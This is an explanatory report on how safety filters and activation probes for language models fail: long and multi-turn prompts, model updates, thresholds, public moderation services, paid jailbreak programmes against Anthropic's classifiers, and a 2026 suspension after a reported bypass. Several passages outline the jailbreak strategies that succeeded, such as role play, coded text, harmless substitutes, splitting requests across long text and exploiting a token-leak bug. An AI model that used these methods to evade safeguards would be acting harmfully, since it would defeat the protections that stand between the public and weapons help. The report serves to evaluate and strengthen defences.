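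Taking the highest score avoids dilution but causes more false alarms. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. One variant that used the highest scores had a false alarm rate of 82% on long prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest of those averages, so a short harmful passage stands out but a single odd token has less effect.

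Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without any long examples, because its designers knew in advance that prompts would get longer.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. This helped a little, but another seed often did much better on the test data. The validation data contained only short prompts, so the researchers couldn't use it to tell which seed or threshold would work well on long ones.

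### Harm spread over several messages

A conversation can also become harmful gradually, without any single message that looks alarming. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 9% of short attacks, although its training data included multi-turn attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%, but it flagged 20% of harmless security conversations, while the probe flagged 11%. More training examples helped less with these attacks than with long prompts, perhaps because the filter has to combine information from several messages rather than find one harmful passage.

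*AgentHazard* (2026) tests filters on harmful tasks for AI agents, divided into steps. Given only the first step, which may be harmless by itself, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the tasks. Given all the steps together, it still flagged only 27%. Three versions of another filter, Qwen3Guard, flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest had about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. A filter therefore needs to see the whole conversation, but that isn't enough to catch most of these tasks. Letting it read the answer together with the prompt can also help.

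Results also depend on whether people or machines wrote the test conversations. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), both Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard reached an AUC of about 1.0 on machine-generated conversations. On conversations written by people, Llama Guard's AUC fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. A developer could not have chosen between the two models from their scores on the machine-generated conversations alone.

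Anthropic warned about tests with single prompts in a paper of 13 November 2026, which covered tests of language models themselves but not of separate filters. Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the intention. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model may handle the first message well but respond badly by the fifth.

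Anthropic recommends having a second language model play the user and respond to each answer, and counting the test as failed if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being inappropriate, a five-answer conversation has a 9.6% chance of including at least one inappropriate answer. A fixed list of single prompts would measure only the 2% rate and would miss failures that depend on earlier messages.

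### When the model under the filter changes

Probes are also vulnerable to updates to the generator, which developers make regularly. After an update, the same text produces activations unlike those the probe was trained on. A filter that takes the text itself as input avoids this problem, although the new generator may also write differently.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They took embeddings, lists of 896 or 1,024 numbers that represent a whole text, from two Qwen language models and trained a linear classifier on them to detect toxic comments. They then added random noise to the embeddings of new comments without changing the classifier. Its AUC was between 85% and 90% without noise. Noise with a strength (σ) below 0.01 lowered the AUC by less than five points, but at 0.028 the AUC was 49.75%, no better than chance.

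The classifier's confidence was little help in detecting errors. On average it fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8. This is because a linear classifier's confidence depends on how far a score is from zero, regardless of sign. If a toxic comment has a score of +2, the classifier labels it toxic with 88% confidence. If noise moves the score to −2, the classifier labels it harmless with the same confidence.

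Sahoo and colleagues describe the damaging noise as tiny, equivalent to turning the embedding by about 1°. Their formula implies a much larger change. It adds separate noise to each of the d numbers in the embedding, so the total length of the noise is about

**σ·√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6**

The embedding has a length of 1, so noise of this size turns it by about 31°. The study also reports a collapse after shifting every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, so the ranking should barely change. The study acknowledges that real updates may behave differently from its noise. It is good evidence that confidence can stay high while a classifier fails, but not that a very small update would make it fail.

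Real updates have usually done less damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes and applied up to twelve updates to each model. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43–54% of cases, and in about 14% it left the AUC below 0.70. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning one model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 8 to 10 points, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

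The updated models usually still contained the information that the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, calculated a transformation that turned the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that counted a case as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70.

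### A threshold that no longer fits

A filter can fail after an update even if its AUC stays the same. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones, but many harmful texts now fall below the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes in 18 comparisons before and after public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. When Mistral's instruction-tuned model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's miss rate rose from 26% to 64%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Between Mistral's base model and its instruction-tuned version, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. Duan's criteria, which use only AUC, would not have flagged a problem in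 any of the 18 comparisons.

Most of the failures made the filter stricter. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in only one. Nine of the ten comparisons where it doubled started from a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and few products would deploy a probe on such a model. In six of the eight comparisons that started from a model with this training, the rate stayed within a factor of two. The two groups also differed in their data and input format, so the gap between them may have other causes.

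Shire and Kim repaired the false alarm rate without retraining the probe, by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they tried this, the rate returned to within about 4% of its target. The miss rate may not return to its old value. After the Mistral update that had caused so many false alarms, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update.

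### Gradual failures, sudden failures and repairs

None of these studies followed a filter through months of use, so they give only indirect evidence of how quickly one would fail. The average miss rate probably rises gradually as a larger share of texts comes from languages the filter handles badly. For someone writing in Burmese, however, ShieldGemma would have failed from the first day. Longer prompts should also dilute an averaged score gradually, though Kramár and colleagues didn't test lengths between short and very long. A model update changes every score at once and can double the miss rate without any change in what users write.

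Retraining works best when developers know what has changed and can get examples of it. It brought performance in other languages close to the English level and let an attention probe handle long prompts. Training on examples of multi-turn attacks left a much higher miss rate. After a model update, a new threshold or a transformation of the activations may be enough, as long as someone tests the filter at the threshold it actually uses. Entrants in the PAN competition could do none of this for the new subjects and languages because they had no labelled examples of them. A developer whose users move to an unfamiliar subject is in the same position until monitoring detects the change and people label some of the new texts.

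## What paid attackers found in filters built to withstand them

Filters can fail by accident when the topic, language or model changes, but paid attackers try to make them fail. The fullest public record of their results is for Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from explaining how to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues described the first version in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues a successor in January 2026. Anthropic offered outsiders thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak against each version. Finding one took far more work than fooling the injury filter of 2022, but people eventually found universal jailbreaks against most versions.

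### Training data from written rules

The developers start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules on what is forbidden and permitted. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. The permitted list includes common medicines, school chemistry and everyday subjects such as gardening. It also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, because this filter is supposed to cover only one category.

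A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every item on both lists, so the developers don't have to search real traffic for rare examples. If a new danger comes up, they can add a rule for it and generate examples.

Harmless examples written from the permitted list supply the near-misses that a random sample of harmless text lacks. Sharma and colleagues tested the value of these examples by training classifiers without them, while keeping a general pool of harmless text. Including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%. The researchers think this is because the threshold has to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. A filter that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

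Paraphrasing the examples, translating them, or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks prepares the filter for wordings and languages the originals lack. Adding more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust, as did using larger models. The larger models also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. This fits the suspicion that Redwood's classifier was too small for its task.

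For the version that outsiders attacked first, the developers added examples from automated red-teaming to the training data. They gave a language model descriptions of known attack techniques and had it write new attacks, some very long or spread over several messages. This method resembles the adversarial training of 2022, with a model in place of the contractors, and it had a similar problem with doubtful examples. For many of the attacks, the target model's answer did not address the original forbidden question. Training on these attacks made the classifier worse, so the developers kept only attacks whose answers matched what an unguarded model would have said. They balanced these with harmless conversations about the same dangerous subjects. Together the two groups usually made up less than 2% of the training data. A later version for chemical weapons left them out because the harmless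 conversations were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the classifier.

The developers also widened the definition of what to block. A filter can't classify the content of a message it can't decode, so they trained the input filter to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the message was about. This blocks many kinds of disguise, but it also blocks some harmless puzzles.

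### Thousands of hours against a very strict filter

About 800 people applied to attack the first version through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of them, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filter blocked them at least three times. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked. They could earn up to $15,000 by finding one strategy that got answers to all ten.

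To score an answer, Sharma and colleagues collected answers to the same question from a model without safeguards and listed the key points they shared. A language model then counted how many of those points the participant's answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could submit an improved report once.

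The study's figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The researchers divided time into equal blocks and counted every block in which a participant sent at least one query. They chose a block length that made the totals match the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave an average estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have overstated their hours, in which case all three numbers are too high.

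Participants filed 113 reports, of which 85 were valid attempts on the right subject. None of them answered all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, though nine answered more than six. By that standard, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. With full detail required, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

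Even these partial successes probably overstate the danger. In most of the high-scoring reports, participants had replaced dangerous terms with vague or harmless ones, or had drawn out very long answers that happened to cover enough of the listed points. The answers contained the right vocabulary but often lacked the details someone would need to act on them. The participants had found a shortcut in the scoring system, much as a classifier learns one from its training data.

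One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had correctly recognised the text. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but somebody who wants weapons instructions can exploit a failure in any part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues later warned, based on their own work, that errors in the surrounding software can undo even a perfect classifier.

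This filter refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is the most important limit on the result. Redwood could accept a false alarm rate of 25% because its system drew another sentence when the filter rejected one. An assistant that refused almost half of ordinary requests would be useless, so the thousands of hours of attacks measured how well a filter can resist when its developers accept far more false alarms than any product could.

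### What six answers out of ten would be worth

If the best attacker got six detailed answers out of ten, the filter might seem to have failed. Sharma and colleagues argue otherwise with a simple model of a weapons project that takes N steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a person with fully detailed instructions completes a step 95% of the time, and a person with half the detail 50% of the time. An attacker who gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest then completes each step with probability

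**0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77**

Compared with an unguarded model, the filter lowers the chance of finishing all N steps of the project by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)ᴺ. That factor is about 36,000 for 50 steps, close to the five orders of magnitude the study reports, but only about eight for ten steps.

The argument explains why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, but the large number depends on allowing only one try at each step. In real projects, people can notice a mistake and ask again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and present the model as an illustration. They also consider the 60% figure generous to attackers, because the flawed scoring inflated it.

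### The version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then built a second system, limited to chemical weapons and based on a smaller model. They expanded the list of permitted subjects and chose new thresholds. This deployable version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the test sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant at that sample size.

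False alarm rates again differed greatly between groups, which the average doesn't show. Among real chats about chemistry, the new filters blocked another 3.4% that Claude would have answered. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of a set of standard chemistry exam questions and 26% of a much harder, graduate-level set. The false alarms therefore mostly affected chemists. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough to interpret the difficult questions correctly.

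To test this system, the researchers generated thousands of jailbreak prompts by combining known techniques, including some kept out of training. Claude refused 14% of the prompts on its own and over 95% with the filters.

This is a large improvement against unfamiliar attacks, but the attacks were a fixed collection that nobody adjusted after seeing how the filter responded. Gilmer and colleagues compared this kind of attack to just another distribution. The 95% and the 4,720 hours also don't describe one system that was both tested by people and practical to use, because people spent those hours attacking the strict filter, while the 95% comes from automated prompts run against the lenient one.

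In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to attack a filter for chemical weapons content. Participants faced eight questions, and an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the strategy for some questions. The successful strategies included role play, coded text and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

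It is tempting to conclude that this filter was weaker than the strict one, which had survived more hours without a universal jailbreak. The numbers can't show that. If universal jailbreaks against both turned up at random about once every 3,700 hours, a programme of 4,720 hours would still find none with probability

**e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 28%**

The test conditions also made the attackers' work easier. The public could use the grader as often as they liked, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have retrained them and investigated people who triggered many blocks. These choices were useful for finding weaknesses, but they make the 3,700 hours a poor estimate of how long a real attack would take.

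### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further attacks exposed two general weaknesses in filters that check the prompt and the answer separately. Some attackers spread a forbidden request over a long, harmless-looking text, so the input filter detected nothing suspicious before the model put the pieces together. Others had the model write its answer in disguised language. If the key to the disguise was in the prompt, even an accurate filter lacked the information to recognise the disguised content when it checked only the answer.

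Such disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may therefore produce instructions with serious mistakes. But the large gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

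The exchange filter addresses both weaknesses by checking the answer in light of the prompt. The developers made it without special training by letting their existing input filter continue reading as the model wrote its answer. They then tested it as before, with eight questions and rewards of up to $25,000, later raised to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

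Because the programmes varied in size, Cunningham and colleagues compared the number of such vulnerabilities per query. The table adds a 95% interval for each rate.

| Filter | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | 0.073% |
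| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.050% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If attackers should find μ vulnerabilities on average, the probability that they find exactly k is

**P(k) = e^(−μ)·μᵏ / k!**

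For the exchange filter, k is 2. The chance of finding two or more would be 2.5% if μ were 0.24, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be 2.5% if μ were 7.2. Dividing these limits by 0.226 million queries gives the interval of 1.1 to 32.0 per million.

The first two intervals overlap almost completely, but that doesn't rule out a real difference between the filters. Attackers found 15 vulnerabilities in these two filters, and the exchange filter received about 25% of the queries. If both filters were equally vulnerable, the exchange filter would have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. Anthropic reports that the exchange filter cut successful attacks by more than half, but a difference this large could easily be chance.

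The evidence is somewhat stronger for exchange filters as a group. The three later systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million. If their true rate matched that of the separate filters, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is suggestive, but the comparison pools systems that differ in more than one way.

Queries aren't independent either. A person who has nearly found a jailbreak may need only a few more attempts, while an automated script can send thousands of useless ones. A skilled attacker who files several reports may base them all on the same idea. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows. A programme that attracts more scripts will also report a lower rate per query for the same filter.

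Anthropic changed other conditions between programmes. The filters protected different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the scoring rules, and paid more for detailed and universal attacks. The extra information and higher rewards should have helped the attackers, so the later filters may have improved by more than the rates suggest. The new questions could have shifted the results in either direction.

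The better reason to prefer an exchange filter is that no amount of extra training can make up for not seeing the prompt. Attack times also favor the exchange filter. Against the separate filters, attackers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, taking an average of 27 hours. The only such jailbreak against the exchange filter took 100 hours. One case is too few to estimate a typical time, and the attackers reported the hours themselves.

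### Two filters that fail differently

In the bounty programme, no single attack got a model guarded by the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The final system replaced the first stage with a probe on Claude's activations. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier and decided those cases by a weighted average of both scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. In tests on stored attacks, this combination did better than either part alone and than two separate language models that together cost more to run.

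Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. If one gives a disguised answer a low score, a high score from the other may still push the average over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the classifier were less closely correlated than those of two classifiers. Each can therefore catch some attacks that the other misses, and an attacker has to find a wording that gets past both.

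Participants attacked this system for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. They found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions, even at half the detail. The vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which looks ordinary next to the average of 33 hours for the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system lasted as long before its first vulnerability, but the shortest of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time, even if the filters are equally strong.

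The system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment between December 2025 and January 2026, in which the filter scored real traffic alongside the system already in use. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate filters refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system reduced that by about a third. The other two exchange filters refused even less. The final system's clearer gain was in computing, as it needed only 3.5% of what the separate filters used.

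*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, reports that AISI's automated attack, developed over months, defeated deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What an hour of attack measures

Total hours are a poor measure of how long each attacker persisted. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each in the first programme and 11 in the public trial. If a universal jailbreak takes one skilled person 100 hours of sustained work, a thousand people who each give up after ten hours may never find it, although together they spend 10,000 hours. A few experts who keep working for weeks could find it, which would explain how they broke the two-stage filter even though it withstood the bounty programme.

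In the first programme, an answer with half the detail earned the full reward, so participants had no reason to improve it further. Anthropic also chose participants partly for their ethical judgement, which was sensible for a programme about weapons but excluded people who would rather sell a jailbreak or keep it for themselves. Someone who values the forbidden information at more than $15,000 might also try harder.

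Automation makes hours of human effort an even less reliable measure of how thoroughly a filter has been tested. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, a short news item from October 2026, reports that an automated system at Anthropic found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours. This is the company's own claim, reported second-hand. If it is right, a filter that has withstood 1,700 hours of human effort may have been searched less thoroughly than an automated system could search it in 48 hours.

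Paid attacks also test a filter only while it is switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's own risk report had disclosed an 11-month gap when those filters did not check exchanges with contractors. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but a filter catches nothing in text it never checks, and no bounty programme would have found the gap by attacking the classifier.

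Anthropic designed these tests, ran them and decided which attacks counted. Its researchers set the pass mark at half the detail, defined how many answers made a vulnerability high-risk and judged which of the four successful entries in the public trial was universal. They also left the programming error out of the count. Because so few attacks succeeded, different decisions could have changed the reported count from none to one in the first programme, or from one to four in the public trial.

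Not all the choices favoured the company. Participants got feedback that a criminal would not have, and the scoring gave them credit for answers of little practical use. Anthropic could have left out the successful attacks on its public trial and the footnote about the outside experts, but it published both. It also had AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the research group FAR.AI and other outside organisations attack various versions. The two studies report these groups' findings in much less detail than the bounty results. Peer reviewers can check the calculations in such a study, but they do not normally repeat thousands of hours of attacks.

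*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how the public evidence confuses outsiders because posts on social media make the models seem easy to break, while some company papers make it seem very hard. Both impressions can be accurate. A post may show one harmful answer, perhaps on a subject that no special filter covers, whereas a company counts only attacks that work on nearly all its questions about weapons. A fair comparison would need the same questions, the same standard for an answer and the same attackers.

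The hours attackers spent are most useful as a measure of the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time. They show that most motivated people with some experience won't get a reliable source of weapons instructions from a model with these filters in a few days, which is an improvement on models protected only by safety training. The hours don't measure the effort needed to reuse a jailbreak. Once somebody shares one, the protection depends on how soon the developer notices, perhaps by monitoring patterns across many requests, and retrains the filter.

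## What is known from filters in public use

Most people who get past a filter in public use have no reason to tell anyone, unlike participants in a bounty programme, whom the developer pays for the successes they report. Developers therefore have to search live traffic for texts that their filter misses, or rely on outsiders to find them.

### How OpenAI searched its traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. The classifier scores each text separately for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and for the most severe forms of the first three. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so random sampling would have found few training examples.

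Public datasets had little on self-harm, so the team first generated examples with GPT-3. They then used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help people choose which texts to label next. In each round they scored a large random sample of traffic with the classifier. They chose some texts for labelling at random, some because they scored above a threshold, and some because they scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

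To measure the benefit of active learning, the team trained one series of classifiers with it and another with random selection. Both series started from 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 texts in each of three rounds, drawn from pools of 500,000. About 40% of the actively selected texts belonged to a forbidden category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively selected texts and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 40 examples compared with two over the three rounds.

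Active learning also produced better classifiers in every category, up to ten times better in rare ones. The tenfold figure is less certain than the counts because the team measured it on about 5,500 texts from traffic, and a random sample of that size would contain only about two hateful threats.

In another experiment, the team compared training sets from different sources. The table gives the AUPRC on real traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1.

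| Category | 90,000 public texts | With 69,000 synthetic texts added | With 60,000 labelled texts from traffic added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic texts were mostly contrasts designed to improve the hate scores. They combined the same negative description with either a group of people or an object, so neither the description nor the group's name was enough to identify hate. These texts improved hate detection, but a smaller amount of labelled traffic improved it about twice as much. For self-harm, a classifier trained without traffic was almost useless.

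Unlabelled traffic helped most when the team had no labelled traffic to train on. The team trained the classifier to represent public texts and traffic so similarly that a second network could not easily distinguish them, which in effect reduces the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. When all the labelled data was public, this training raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training set included labelled traffic, the gain was only 0.011, and the score for hate fell slightly.

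Active learning is worst at finding the texts that the classifier is most wrong about. If the classifier confidently rates a forbidden text as harmless, the text can only be selected at random. Suppose 1 in 10,000 texts is like this, and a third of the 2,000 texts selected in each round are random. A pool of 500,000 would contain about 50 of these texts, but people would label only about one every 15 rounds.

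The team's check of its human labels had a similar gap. Most texts are harmless, so labellers and auditors would agree on nearly all of them even if the labellers missed every rare case. For each category, the auditors therefore reviewed ten texts that labellers had marked as forbidden and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. Neither set could include a forbidden text that the labeller had marked as harmless and the classifier had scored at 50% or below.

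Internal testers found some errors by attacking the classifier directly. A hash sign, for example, led to high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Markov and colleagues also acknowledged that the classifier was weak on misspellings and that they had not rigorously tested it in languages other than English.

### An audit from outside

Providers have disclosed less about some later moderation services. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them with more than five million queries between March and August 2024: Amazon's service, OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's text moderation service. Only Amazon had disclosed what type of model it used.

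Such an audit requires no access to the model. The auditors send texts that people have already labelled and record the scores, so they can count misses that no user has noticed. Two of the four datasets, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), contain implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or coded phrases instead of slurs. Civil Comments contains longer and more explicit comments. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

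| Service | ToxiGen (implicit, partly machine-written) | SBIC (implicit, written by people) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% / 7.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 8.1% / 7.5% |
| Google | 35.5% / 39.1% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 1.8% / 58.4% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 28.1% / 20.4% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 25.6% / 17.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 20.9% / 3.3% |

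All five services missed a larger share of implicit hate than of explicit hate. The table probably understates OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen. The study gives an accuracy of 70.3% for the same test, which implies a miss rate of about 54% with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

Some of these misses come from the choice of threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its AUC was 83% and it flagged almost no harmless texts, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Platforms that use these services can set their own thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give them better guidance on choosing them.

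A different threshold would not fix errors that come from treating a group's name as a sign of hate. ToxiGen had 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and Google's service flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The audit also found that the services too often flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and counter-speech, which challenges hate and often quotes it. Röttger and colleagues had found the same problem with counter-speech in Perspective four years earlier.

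The same group can suffer from both kinds of error. Most services missed a lot of the hate aimed at disabled people, while Google's also flagged much harmless text about them. Hartmann and colleagues trace such problems partly to narrow training data. They cite a well-known dataset in which one author wrote 90% of the racist tweets, so a classifier could learn that author's habits instead of what makes a text racist.

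The audit's miss rates apply to these collections, not to any platform's traffic, which outsiders usually can't sample. The researchers repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but providers can change their services at any time, so the 2024 figures may not describe the services in 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted a commercial model because a deployed safeguard had reportedly failed. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters meant to block help with cyberattacks.

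According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reuters reported that Amazon's chief executive was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with senior officials that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, The Straits Times).

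On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get past the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

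Accounts of the hours before the order differ, and Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises several. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with the company's position told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security threat. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns.

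Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow, not universal, because it gave access only to a specific behaviour. Testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. The company later said that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

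The comparison with weaker models shows that what the Amazon researchers obtained was probably not very dangerous. It doesn't show how much more a determined attacker could have obtained with the same method, just as the texts Redwood's contractors submitted didn't show the worst that its filter would accept. Anthropic's proposal for rating jailbreaks scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools separately from how many different tasks it works for. The other two criteria are how much effort an attack requires and how easily others could discover the method.

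The disagreement also depended partly on what counts as a miss. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This resembles Ziegler's suggestion to train a filter on a wide definition and judge it by a narrow one. In Anthropic's view, the bypass only let through requests within the margin, so the filter had failed by the wide definition but not by the narrow one.

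The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Public access resumed the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

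Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique, which Anthropic had specifically trained the filter to stop.

### Misses that nobody reports

Developers usually learn of a miss in public use only if somebody notices it and reports it. On a public platform, readers can report a hateful post that the filter let through. In a private exchange with a language model, the only person who sees a forbidden answer is often the one who wanted it. The number of reported misses is therefore a product of several quantities:

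**reported misses = forbidden requests × miss rate × chance that someone notices and reports a miss**

Reported misses can fall while actual misses rise. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 forbidden requests a year. In the first year it misses 100 of them (1%), and people report 20 of those misses. In the second year it misses 200 (2%), but attackers hide their activity better and people report only 10. Fewer reports could also mean that the filter has improved or that fewer people are trying to get past it. Statistical methods can estimate unreported misses under some assumptions, but the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

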